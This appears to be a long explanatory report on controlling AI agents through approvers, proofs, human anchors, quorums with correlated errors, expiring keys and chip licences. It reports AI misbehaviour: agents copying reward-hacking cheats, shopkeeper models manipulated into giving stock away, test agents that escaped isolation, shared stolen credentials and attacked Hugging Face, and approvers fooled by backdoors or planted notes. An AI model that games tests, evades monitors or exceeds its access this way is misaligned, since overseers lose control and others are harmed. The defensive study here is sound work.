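| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who chose at random would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the overseers did better than chance there, but they would still fail about nine times in ten.

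These percentages are rough, because Engels and colleagues did not run a complete chain. They played single games between existing models, fitted lines to the ratings and calculated how a chain would perform. The opponents deceived because they had been instructed to, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Newer models may also have different strengths.

The differences among the games are more useful to someone designing oversight. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, which favours the overseer as models improve. In Backdoor Code, capability helped attackers more than auditors. Stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors, though these were no harder to detect than weaker attackers' backdoors.

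A long chain can be unreliable even if each link is good. If each of ten links holds with probability 0.95, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds with probability:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A fourteen-link chain is more likely to fail than to hold. For a ten-link chain to hold 95% of the time, each link must hold about 99.5% of the time.

The condition "given that the earlier ones have held" matters because failures can be related. If each link has a 5% chance of failing overall, a ten-link chain could hold anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. It would hold 50% of the time if no two links ever failed together, and 95% if a single shared fault broke them all. The calculation applies only to a chain in which each system vouches for the next. Where several approvers read the same request, one refusal can be enough to stop it.

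### When judging is easier than doing

The chain of approvers could be short if judging an action takes much less ability than performing it. The billing agent may need hours to find out why customers are paying twice, but a simple program can compare the corrected invoices with the orders in seconds. People could inspect that program themselves, so a capable judge need not raise the same doubts as the agent.

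Approval works if any harm is visible in what the approver examines, but some harm isn't. For example, an agent could add a fault to invoice software that takes effect only next March. The agent needs only one place to hide the fault, while the approver has to consider all the ways the program could run. The approver may also lack a fact that it can't work out however capable it is, such as which files belong to a colleague.

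Engels and colleagues found some support for the idea that judging is easier in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers won little more than half of their games against the weakest auditors. But attackers gained more from extra ability, so the auditors' advantage would shrink as both sides improved. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company that relies on this idea should therefore retest it with each new model.

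### A gate that checks proofs

The gap in difficulty between doing work and checking it is widest in mathematics. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of strings to search through grows exponentially with length, but checking a finished proof only requires confirming that each step follows the rules. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for the MetaMath proof system with 300 lines of code and a running time proportional to the proof's length. A hostile AI system, however intelligent, cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker.

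The billing company could use such a checker as follows:

1. People write a specification: no order may lead to more than one charge.
2. The agent writes new invoice software and a proof that the software meets the specification.
3. A gate runs the checker and installs the software only if the proof passes.

Programs that come with such proofs are called proof-carrying code, an idea that the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Engineers can read the checker's 300 lines themselves, so it does not need an AI approver. Tegmark and Omohundro would eventually build hardware that refuses to run any program without a suitable proof.

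This is the best answer to the regress for the properties it covers, because it replaces trust in an intelligent judge with trust in a small, simple device. It also implements a gate that blocks whatever it cannot check.

The main weakness is the specification. Software that never charges anybody would satisfy the specification above. If people changed it to require exactly one charge per order, the software could still charge the wrong amount. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave specifications to people, with AI helping to find omissions, but people would then have to judge whether the AI's advice was complete. Someone must also control changes to the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a higher set of rules for this, which might require a vote.

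A proof is also limited to a mathematical description of a machine, which the real machine may not match. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides an extra component in a chip, and a rare instruction slowly charges it until it gives the attacker access. They list reliable sensors, verified hardware and tamper detection among the unsolved problems. Even with perfect hardware, correct invoice software will produce wrong invoices if the order database is wrong.

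Much of an approver's work also has no precise specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provably safe systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. The gate can therefore check a program that a language model has written, but not the model's opinion that an angry customer deserves a refund. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and finding the proof. AI has since become much better at both, so the specification is now probably the bigger obstacle.

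Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only way to control very capable AI. If nobody can prove a safety property, they argue, some way to violate it must exist, and a capable adversary may find it. This is a good reason to demand proofs for software that guards a weapons laboratory, but a weaker one for a billing system, whose owner can tolerate a few wrong invoices and correct them.

### Human judgement as an anchor

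Another proposal ends the chain with people without having them approve each action. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an anchor as a point where outside information, or a standard that people have authorised, enters an AI system.

They argue that adding monitors cannot replace an anchor. Suppose two runs of an agent leave identical records, but the agent kept to its goal in one and departed from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so one verdict will be wrong. A second monitor reading the same record has the same problem. For example, the billing agent's log may show that it cancelled a duplicate charge. If the customer had placed two identical orders, the second charge was correct, but the log would look the same. Only outside evidence, such as the warehouse's delivery records, can show whether the charge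 was a duplicate.

The argument shows that the chain needs outside information, but the warehouse's database could supply this without a person. Li and colleagues accept that companies can automate routine checks after validating them, but they reserve authorising and revising the goal for people. They reason that the system exists to serve human purposes, so the authority behind its standards has to trace back to a person or an institution.

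"Who approves the approver?" combines two questions. The first is whether the approver judges accurately. Putting a person at the top does not settle this, because people miss things too. The second is who has the right to decide what the approver should allow. The final answer to that can be the billing company's head of security, whose authority comes from the board and does not depend on judging better than the model.

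Li and colleagues also draw a parallel with Turing's work on logic. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a mathematician can add that consistency as a new axiom and repeat the process with the stronger system. Adding each axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always determine which ways of continuing are valid. The parallel supports the claim that a system of rules needs something from outside, but it does not show that people can reliably supply it, since they may also choose a bad continuation.

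Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the checks on a long task can be. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, and the designer wants a whole segment to be correct with probability at least τ, the longest segment is:

L* = ⌊ln τ ÷ ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, a segment can have up to 13 units, so a task of 100 units needs eight checkpoints. If each checkpoint corrects 99% of the faulty segments that reach it and leaves the correct ones alone, the risk that at least one checkpoint fails is at most 3.8%.

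That result depends heavily on the 99% correction rate. If checkpoints correct 90% of faulty segments, the same formula gives a limit of 33%. If they did only as well as Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, the limit would be almost 99%. A careful reviewer would presumably do better, but a company should measure this before it relies on its reviewers as anchors. It should also put a check before each irreversible action, because a check after unit 13 comes too late if the agent sent the wrong invoices at unit 6.

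### Guardians who watch one another

Hurwicz agreed that an endless chain could not work, since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But he observed that societies enforce many rules reasonably well, and he tried to explain why.

Sometimes no guardian is necessary. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, which work roughly like a fixed rule. In other cases, an honest person with enough power or respect disciplines the rest. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. Using an AI intervenor to end the regress of approvers would assume what is in dispute, which is that people already have reason to trust one of the approvers.

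Elections are another solution. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates, so they guard the top even though other guardians watch over them. The billing company's customers have a similar role. Those who pay twice can tell that something is wrong without understanding the approver, and they can complain or leave. Their complaints are valuable evidence because they come from outside the chain of models. But customers can complain only after the harm is done, and only if they notice it, and a customer whose details have leaked may never find out.

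Self-interest can also motivate overseers. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials organised a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. The sting advanced the senior officials' careers and protected them from blame. A company can copy the sting by planting dangerous requests to test its approver. The incentive is harder to copy, because a model has no obvious career to advance and may not respond to rewards as an ambitious official would.

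Hurwicz's most direct answer to the regress is to arrange the guards in a circle. One guard protects the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. If the first also watches the third, three guards are enough for everyone to be watched. Hurwicz said the circle works provided that watching produces truthful behaviour.

That condition fails if the guards agree to share the treasure, or if they all overlook the same thief. Human guards at least notice different things and have different motives. Copies of one model have the same training, and as Mahran writes, "Two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor." If the billing company had three copies of its approver check one another in a circle, every copy would have a guard, but all three might still miss the same harmful change.

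## Is it safer to split a key among several AI systems?

Several approvers can share the power to approve instead of checking one another in a circle. An action then goes ahead only when enough of them agree. Banks have long applied a two-person rule to vaults, and armed forces to nuclear weapons, so that nobody can act alone, however senior.

### Any two of three

In cryptography the rule becomes a quorum: any *m* of *n* holders must sign. The simplest version gives each holder a private key, and the gateway counts the valid signatures. Another version splits a single key into shares, by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever issues the key picks a random number, say 4, and gives holder number *x* this share:

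share(x) = remainder of (7 + 4x) ÷ 11

The three shares are 0, 4 and 8, the values of 7 + 4x at x = 1, 2 and 3 in arithmetic modulo 11. Any two of them determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key, 7. A single share fits every key from 0 to 10 equally well, so a thief with one share learns nothing about the key. Real keys are far larger numbers, and a quorum of *m* holders needs a curve with *m* unknown coefficients instead of a line. Somebody still has to combine the shares to use the key, and could then keep a copy. Threshold signatures remove this weakness because the holders compute a joint signature without assembling the key.

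When any *m* of *n* holders can authorise an action, an attacker needs *m* of them to authorise anything and *n* − *m* + 1 to block it. If the billing company required two of three officers to sign with its root key, a thief or blackmailer who controlled one officer could not sign anything, and the company could still act if one officer were ill. The second officer would also catch honest mistakes, provided they checked what they were signing. The rule fails if two officers conspire or both believe the same lie.

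The cryptography works just as well when the holders are AI systems. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, a 2026 paper, describes agents that carry out an action because a message claims that another agent has approved it. Its remedy is for the approver to sign an approval for that task only, and for the software to check the approval against a policy file. If each approver's key also sits on a separate machine with a separate administrator, stealing one key is not enough. But the gateway can only count signatures, and three copies of one model may produce three valid signatures that reflect what is in effect a single opinion.

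### One in a thousand or one in twenty

Suppose three AI approvers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and an action goes ahead only if all three agree. If their errors are independent, the share of harmful requests that pass is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests fall into a blind spot that all three approvers share. Each approver misses all of these, so to miss 10% overall it must miss about 5.3% of the others. The share that passes is then:

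0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

Of 1,000 harmful requests, 50 now get through instead of 1, although each approver is as accurate as before. Seven more approvers with the same blind spot would still let those 50 through. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can make matters much worse by sending only requests that fall into it.

Extra approvers also refuse more harmless requests. If each refuses 1% of them, independently of the others, the share that at least one refuses is:

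1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%

At the billing company's 72,000 requests a day, that means about 2,100 needless refusals instead of 720. The company could avoid most of them by requiring only two approvals out of three.

| Rule | Harmful requests passed, independent errors | Harmful requests passed, 5% shared blind spot | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 1% |
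| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3% |

Requiring two approvals instead of three lets through 28 times as many harmful requests if the approvers' errors are independent, but only 15% more if they have the shared blind spot. In the shared case, needless refusals also fall to a hundredth of their previous level. Requiring unanimity is therefore worth the extra refusals only if the approvers make different mistakes.

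### A second agent and a second person

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that having one agent act and another review gives weaker security than dividing the two jobs between people. Their agenda for the field draws on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Approval by several parties works because the reviewers know different things and make relatively uncorrelated errors. Agents that learned from similar data probably share blind spots, and the same hostile text may mislead all of them. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against making review by other agents the main safeguard. They prefer human review, limits that hardware enforces, or formal proof.

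The comparison with people assumes that the people pay attention. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If two such testers had to agree and their errors were independent, about 75% of the commands would still pass (0.864²). Independence cannot make up for reviewers who rarely catch anything. Anthropic's AI approver missed 11%, so three copies of it would let through only 11% even if they shared every blind spot. The case for a second person is much stronger when that person is a careful engineer with time to read, as the two-person rule assumes.

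### Programs that failed together

Engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system takes the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

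Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time.

However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If their errors had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. In one shared mistake, more than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson could not attribute this to the specification. People working alone make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

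The result counts against assuming that programs fail independently, but not against using several of them. Multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together. Still, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

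### How alike language models are

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Using more accurate models as approvers may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that the models share.

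Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Nine models with a measured φ of 0.391 are worth 2.18 votes, and adding more models with the same φ could not raise that above about 2.6.

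People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 forecasting study, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and cites earlier research that puts the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. This supports Gekker and colleagues, though the models are old and forecasting differs from approval.

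Most of these studies measure majority voting, which is a poor guide to a quorum where one refusal stops the action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Similarly, Kohli's nine models were each wrong on about a third of the items, but all nine were wrong together on only 51 of 1,000. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, so the models do tend to fail on the same items. Even so, a panel in which any member could object would have objected to most of the errors. It would also have objected to many correct answers, because all nine were right on only 290 items.

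### The manager of the office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives an example of one model having to approve another's decisions. A Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and kept giving things away to staff who asked nicely. Anthropic then added a manager model, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval.

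Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gave up the whole price of a sale. The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. In one case, both were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958, and a member of staff had to stop them.

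The onion contract is better evidence of a shared blind spot than the approval rate, because nobody recorded which requests for leniency should have been refused. Anthropic also changed the shopkeeper's model, tools and instructions during the experiment, so the effect of the manager is hard to isolate. Anthropic thought the manager helped less than a fixed procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later ran a version of the shop in their newsroom, where anyone who could persuade the shopkeeper could also try to persuade its manager. In an account reprinted by To Vima, the reporters describe obtaining nearly all the stock for free and staging a "boardroom coup" against the manager.

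### When agents see one another's cheating

A refusal may also fail to contain the behaviour it blocks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. Agents could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test required, which their instructions prohibited.

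When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer decide which work to accept, and it approved 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly every cheat in the record was now marked "rejected", but 59 of the 172 agents who read it next still cheated.

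These results concern agents that do work, and Vaid did not test whether approvers copy one another. The reviewer's performance is good news for AI approval. It ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents it reviewed, and still caught 171 of 172 cheats. Two copies of a model therefore don't necessarily share a weakness when one of them only has to judge. But the cheats were visible in short programs, and the figure does not measure how much honest work the reviewer rejected.

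The experiments suggest that a company with a quorum should keep refused requests out of the record that other agents read, though Vaid has yet to test this. They also suggest that a wrong approval does more harm, because other agents may take it as permission. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

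It would be sensible to hide approvers' votes from one another until all of them have decided. People use secret ballots for similar reasons, and hiding the votes takes almost no effort.

### Different developers

Choosing approvers from different companies may reduce shared failures no more than choosing different models from the same company. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents over 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to the other. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing that model from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

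Mixing models therefore helps, but whether they come from different companies is a poor guide to how much. Developers train on much of the same public text and test against the same benchmarks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports research in which combining models gave less than half the gain in reliability expected if they failed independently, and the gain depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing a quorum's members by how often they have failed together on the kind of request being considered.

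The billing company could do this with planted requests, provided that it records each approver's verdict separately. The useful figure is a conditional one:

share that passes both = miss rate of A × miss rate of B on the requests A missed

A second approver that misses 20% of harmful requests but catches half of those the first one misses is a better partner than one that misses only 5% but catches none of those the first one misses. Very low joint miss rates are hard to establish by testing with planted requests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one harmful request in 1,000 passes the whole quorum, the company would need about 3,000 planted requests without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The tolerable failure rates for such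 software are so low that no practical experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

Using models from different developers does add a protection that test scores don't measure. If the quorum needs models from two companies, a dishonest employee or an intruder at one of them cannot approve an action alone.

### Different records

Approvers can also differ in what they read. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that models from different makers can still fail together if they judge the same corrupted evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this on approvers of supplier payments, so it is the evidence closest to the billing company's problem.

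Zanolini used twelve approvers, made up of three copies of each of four small models. One copy of each model checked the payment against the invoice email, another against the company's record of the supplier, and the third against the supplier's website. All twelve also saw the paying agent's written justification. An attacker could try to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one refused.

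Frauds succeeded only through a falsified record, which, with rare exceptions, fooled only the approvers who read it. Knowing which models came from the same family did not help to predict which would fail together. Misleading notes in the justification led approvers across all three records to refuse correct payments, but rarely to approve a fraud.

Zanolini therefore proposed a quorum that counts records instead of votes. A payment goes ahead if the approvers who agree have read at least two different records between them. In a test on new data, this rule refused 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule refused 7.4% and a simple majority refused 57%. Zanolini's rule and the best vote-counting rule let through the same share of frauds, about 0.1%.

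Stronger models still needed separate records. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored almost all the planted notes, but each approved a fraud whenever the record it read was false. Opus, Astra and an earlier Gemini model gave identical verdicts in all 1,020 cases that Zanolini compared. Having models from three developers check the same forged invoice would have been no better than having one model check it.

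Separate records suit payments because each record is enough to check the account and the amount, but some decisions need several facts at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. After discussion, groups of most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, reached about 85%. The agents tended to settle on facts they all already knew. Approvers with different information should therefore vote separately rather than having to agree on a common view. If the facts make sense only together, at least one approver needs to see all of them.

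For the change to the billing company's live software, one model could read the new code while another received only the invoices that the code produced from a copy of November's data. A misleading comment in the code could fool the first model but would not reach the second.

### A signatory that nobody can persuade

Zanolini's rule could block correct payments. One planted note led ten of the twelve approvers to refuse them. The two that still approved had both read the invoice, so the gateway could not distinguish this case from a fraud with a forged invoice and had to refuse. Zanolini then added a thirteenth approver, an ordinary program that compared the payment with the company's own record of the supplier. No note could influence this program, and its approval supplied the second record, so the correct payment could go ahead.

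Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends the same kind of mixture more generally, combining rule-based checks, human review, and models with different training. It warns that a fault shared by all the approvers looks exactly like genuine agreement, so it suggests treating unanimity on an unfamiliar or ambiguous request as a possible warning sign.

A fixed rule is useful even if it catches little by itself. Suppose the company adds a program that compares each test invoice with the customer's order and detects half of the harmful changes that all the models miss. The share of harmful changes that pass would fall from 5% to about 2.5%, which adding more copies of the models could not achieve. But the program can check only what it has a record of. It would pass a change that charges the right amounts but also leaks customers' addresses. Similarly, all of Zanolini's approvers would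 pass a correctly completed payment that nobody should have requested.

A person is the most independent signatory, but by far the weakest if the company asks for signatures at the wrong times. Anthropic's testers, faced with a stream of routine prompts, would have added almost no protection beyond what its AI approver provided. An engineer who signs only changes to the live software, and who sees the test invoices beside the code, is far more likely to notice that customers are about to be charged twice.

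## Can expiring keys give people control without approving each act?

If an engineer signs only changes to the live software, everything else the agent does relies on permissions that somebody granted earlier. The company can make those permissions temporary by using keys that expire unless somebody renews them. A slow key holder can then stop a fast process by doing nothing. Many trains have a similar safeguard, in which the brakes come on if the driver faints and stops pressing a handle or pedal.

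The billing company's repair agent has a credential that lasts an hour. If the engineer distrusts what the agent is doing, the credential service can refuse to issue another, and the gateway will reject all the agent's requests after the hour ends. This cuts off the agent's access without anyone having to find it, understand its plan or persuade it to stop.

### Six hundred actions or six million

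An agent can still act between the decision to stop it and the end of its key. The most it can do in that time is:

actions after the decision ≤ rate of action × remaining life of the key

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a second and has renewed its key just before the decision.

| Life of the key | Actions still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 |
| 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 |
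| 1 week | about 6 million |

If the decision comes at a random moment, the average is half of these figures.

The rate has to include everything that holds a copy of the key, so an agent and four equally fast helpers sharing its key could take 3,000 actions in the last minute. The remaining life has to include that of any keys the agent has saved up. The bound also covers only the actions taken after somebody decides to stop the agent. If nobody notices a fault for two days, the agent will already have taken 1.7 million actions, and using a one-minute key instead of a 15-minute one will prevent only 8,400 further actions.

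An expiry time does not cap the harm an agent can do, because one permitted action can send ten thousand wrong invoices. A short-lived key therefore also needs fixed limits on what each action can do. Expiry also doesn't undo earlier actions. If the agent has scheduled a nightly job that runs under the company's key, the job will continue after the agent's key expires.

### Who renews the key?

Keys that expire quickly bring back the volume problem if a person has to renew each one. Fifty agents with one-minute keys would again need 17 reviewers. But if software renews every key automatically, the agents no longer stop when people do nothing.

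The company could combine two expiry times. An engineer signs a permit for an eight-hour shift, and the credential service issues one-minute keys while the permit is valid. If the engineer cancels the permit, the agent can take at most 600 more actions. If the engineer falls ill just after signing it, the agent can take up to 288,000 before the shift ends. The arrangement works well only if somebody notices a problem and cancels the permit. The company could reduce the risk when nobody is watching by issuing read-only permits at night.

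### Withdrawing a key early

Revoking a key is faster than waiting for it to expire, but only if every gateway is notified. A gateway can verify a signed credential without contacting the service that issued it. This saves time and lets work continue if the service fails, but the gateway will also accept a credential that the service has revoked. The company could have the gateway check with the service before each request, which adds delay and makes every agent depend on that service. Or the service could send out lists of revoked keys, which have no effect until they arrive. If a list arrives late, expiry still limits how long a revoked key can be used.

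An attack in July 2026 shows why withdrawal has to be fast. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

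On 10 July one agent found two working credentials for Hugging Face and immediately posted them where the other agents could read them. By early 12 July the agents had broken into much of the company's infrastructure. On 13 July, about three days after the credentials were posted, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports roughly 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days. That averages fewer than three a minute, although most of the work fell on a single day. The agents were not especially fast, and they did so much because their access lasted for days.

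Credentials that lasted an hour might have expired before any agent found them. However, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attackers collecting more credentials as they moved through its systems over a weekend. Those credentials would also have needed to expire quickly, and the service that issued them would have had to stay out of the agents' reach.

Withdrawing keys did work once it happened. One agent in METR's records found that a token had expired, considered making a new one and decided to wait. Another told the others that a token no longer worked. Most of the agents had already stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. Hugging Face could withdraw only its own keys, whereas ending an agent's run stops it from using any key.

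The two companies also acted separately. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began revoking the affected credentials on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke the ones it had found there, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A company that lets outside agents use its services probably needs to know in advance whom to call.

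### Authority that depends on the agent's condition

Renewing a key adds little protection if the agent can get a new one just by asking. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes making authority depend on evidence that the agent is still fit to use it. A person or organisation sets the maximum authority the agent can have, and the system works out how much of that authority current evidence justifies. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applicable. For example, a test report on the billing agent may be genuine, and therefore valid, but no longer applicable because the developer has since replaced the model.

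The agent's authority can shrink even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in a calm market. If prices start swinging violently, the system could lower the agent's limits, require a person's approval for each trade, or let the agent only make recommendations. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, up to the ceiling.

This method also addresses a gap in ordinary expiry. Suppose the system approves an order while the agent's authority is at version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the trading limit, which creates version 42. A simple queue would still send the order because it was approved. In Shajari's design, the gateway compares the version numbers just before the order takes effect and rejects the order because they differ. The agent must seek approval again under the new limit.

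Shajari tested the design in prepared scenarios with a simulated broker, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs elsewhere. The design also depends on somebody listing the conditions that matter. If the billing company forgets to record that its tests covered only domestic invoices, the agent will keep its authority when the first foreign invoices arrive.

### Why run licences limit projects

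Run licences apply the same idea to AI chips, but they suit a different purpose. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer has 10,000 of them:

10²⁶ operations ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ a second) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

A training run of that size would need 17 weekly licences, so whoever signs them has many chances to stop it. One of the same chips might write a command that deletes a database in less than a second. A licence long enough for ordinary work could not prevent that command, and the chip cannot tell it from a harmless one. If the company rents the chip, refusing the licence would also stop work for other customers. A run licence can therefore end a large project or shut down a whole data centre, but control over single actions has to come from credentials and gateways.

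### Chips that need a stream of keys

*Crypto-fed Computation*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes three ways to make chips depend on a supply of keys. In each, the hardware slows down or stops if the supply ends.

- Coins: The chips control a digital wallet. To perform a certain number of operations, they must send tokens to an address from which nobody can recover them. An outside controller keeps the chips running by adding tokens. Aguirre was unsure how to prevent someone from intercepting the payment and faking its confirmation.
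- Signed messages: The chip sends a signed request for more operations to a separate hardware controller, which answers with a signed permission or refuses. One controller could serve many chips, but the chip's communication software would have to be very secure.
- Many keys: The manufacturer combines a text with each of a set of secret random numbers, and passes each combination through a function that nobody can practically reverse. It builds the text and the results into the chip. When the controller supplies one of the numbers, the chip repeats the calculation, finds the matching result and unlocks a fixed number of operations. Each number works once, so the chip can perform only a limited amount of work in its lifetime.

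Aguirre presents these as early ideas and asks experts to find better ones. He also warns that hardware might request more keys than it needs and save them, which would let it run longer after a decision to stop.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* develops the signed-message approach in much more detail. Its design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout a chip. Each block works as follows:

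1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block disables the part of the chip that it controls.

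Because the number is new each time, an old licence won't work again. An attacker would also have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The paper estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. It explains that the chip should stop by default because nobody can reliably switch off a chip remotely if its location is unknown and its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

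Flexible hardware guarantees would enforce more complicated rules. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, secure processor that can inspect and block everything entering or leaving the chip. The processor's software might limit the size of a training run, or require a valid licence only for computations above a certain size. Several parties would have to sign any change to these rules, and a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

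A licence can also depend on what a chip reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that regularly send certificates about their work and lose some functions unless a confirmation arrives in time. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes licensing a model's training or use in small amounts, so that an authority could turn the model off by withholding the next licence. He accepts that such controls would affect smaller and smaller groups of chips as hardware improves, and that better algorithms could make limits on computation much less useful.

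### A weekly signature for the whole world

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposes a much blunter control in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies all sign once a week. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not in practice keep one running without keeping them all running.

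Buterin wants a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if AI starts to look catastrophically dangerous. He argues that it would do little harm to developers until someone used it. Consumer devices would be exempt. According to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, he thinks the requirement to go online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to these devices.

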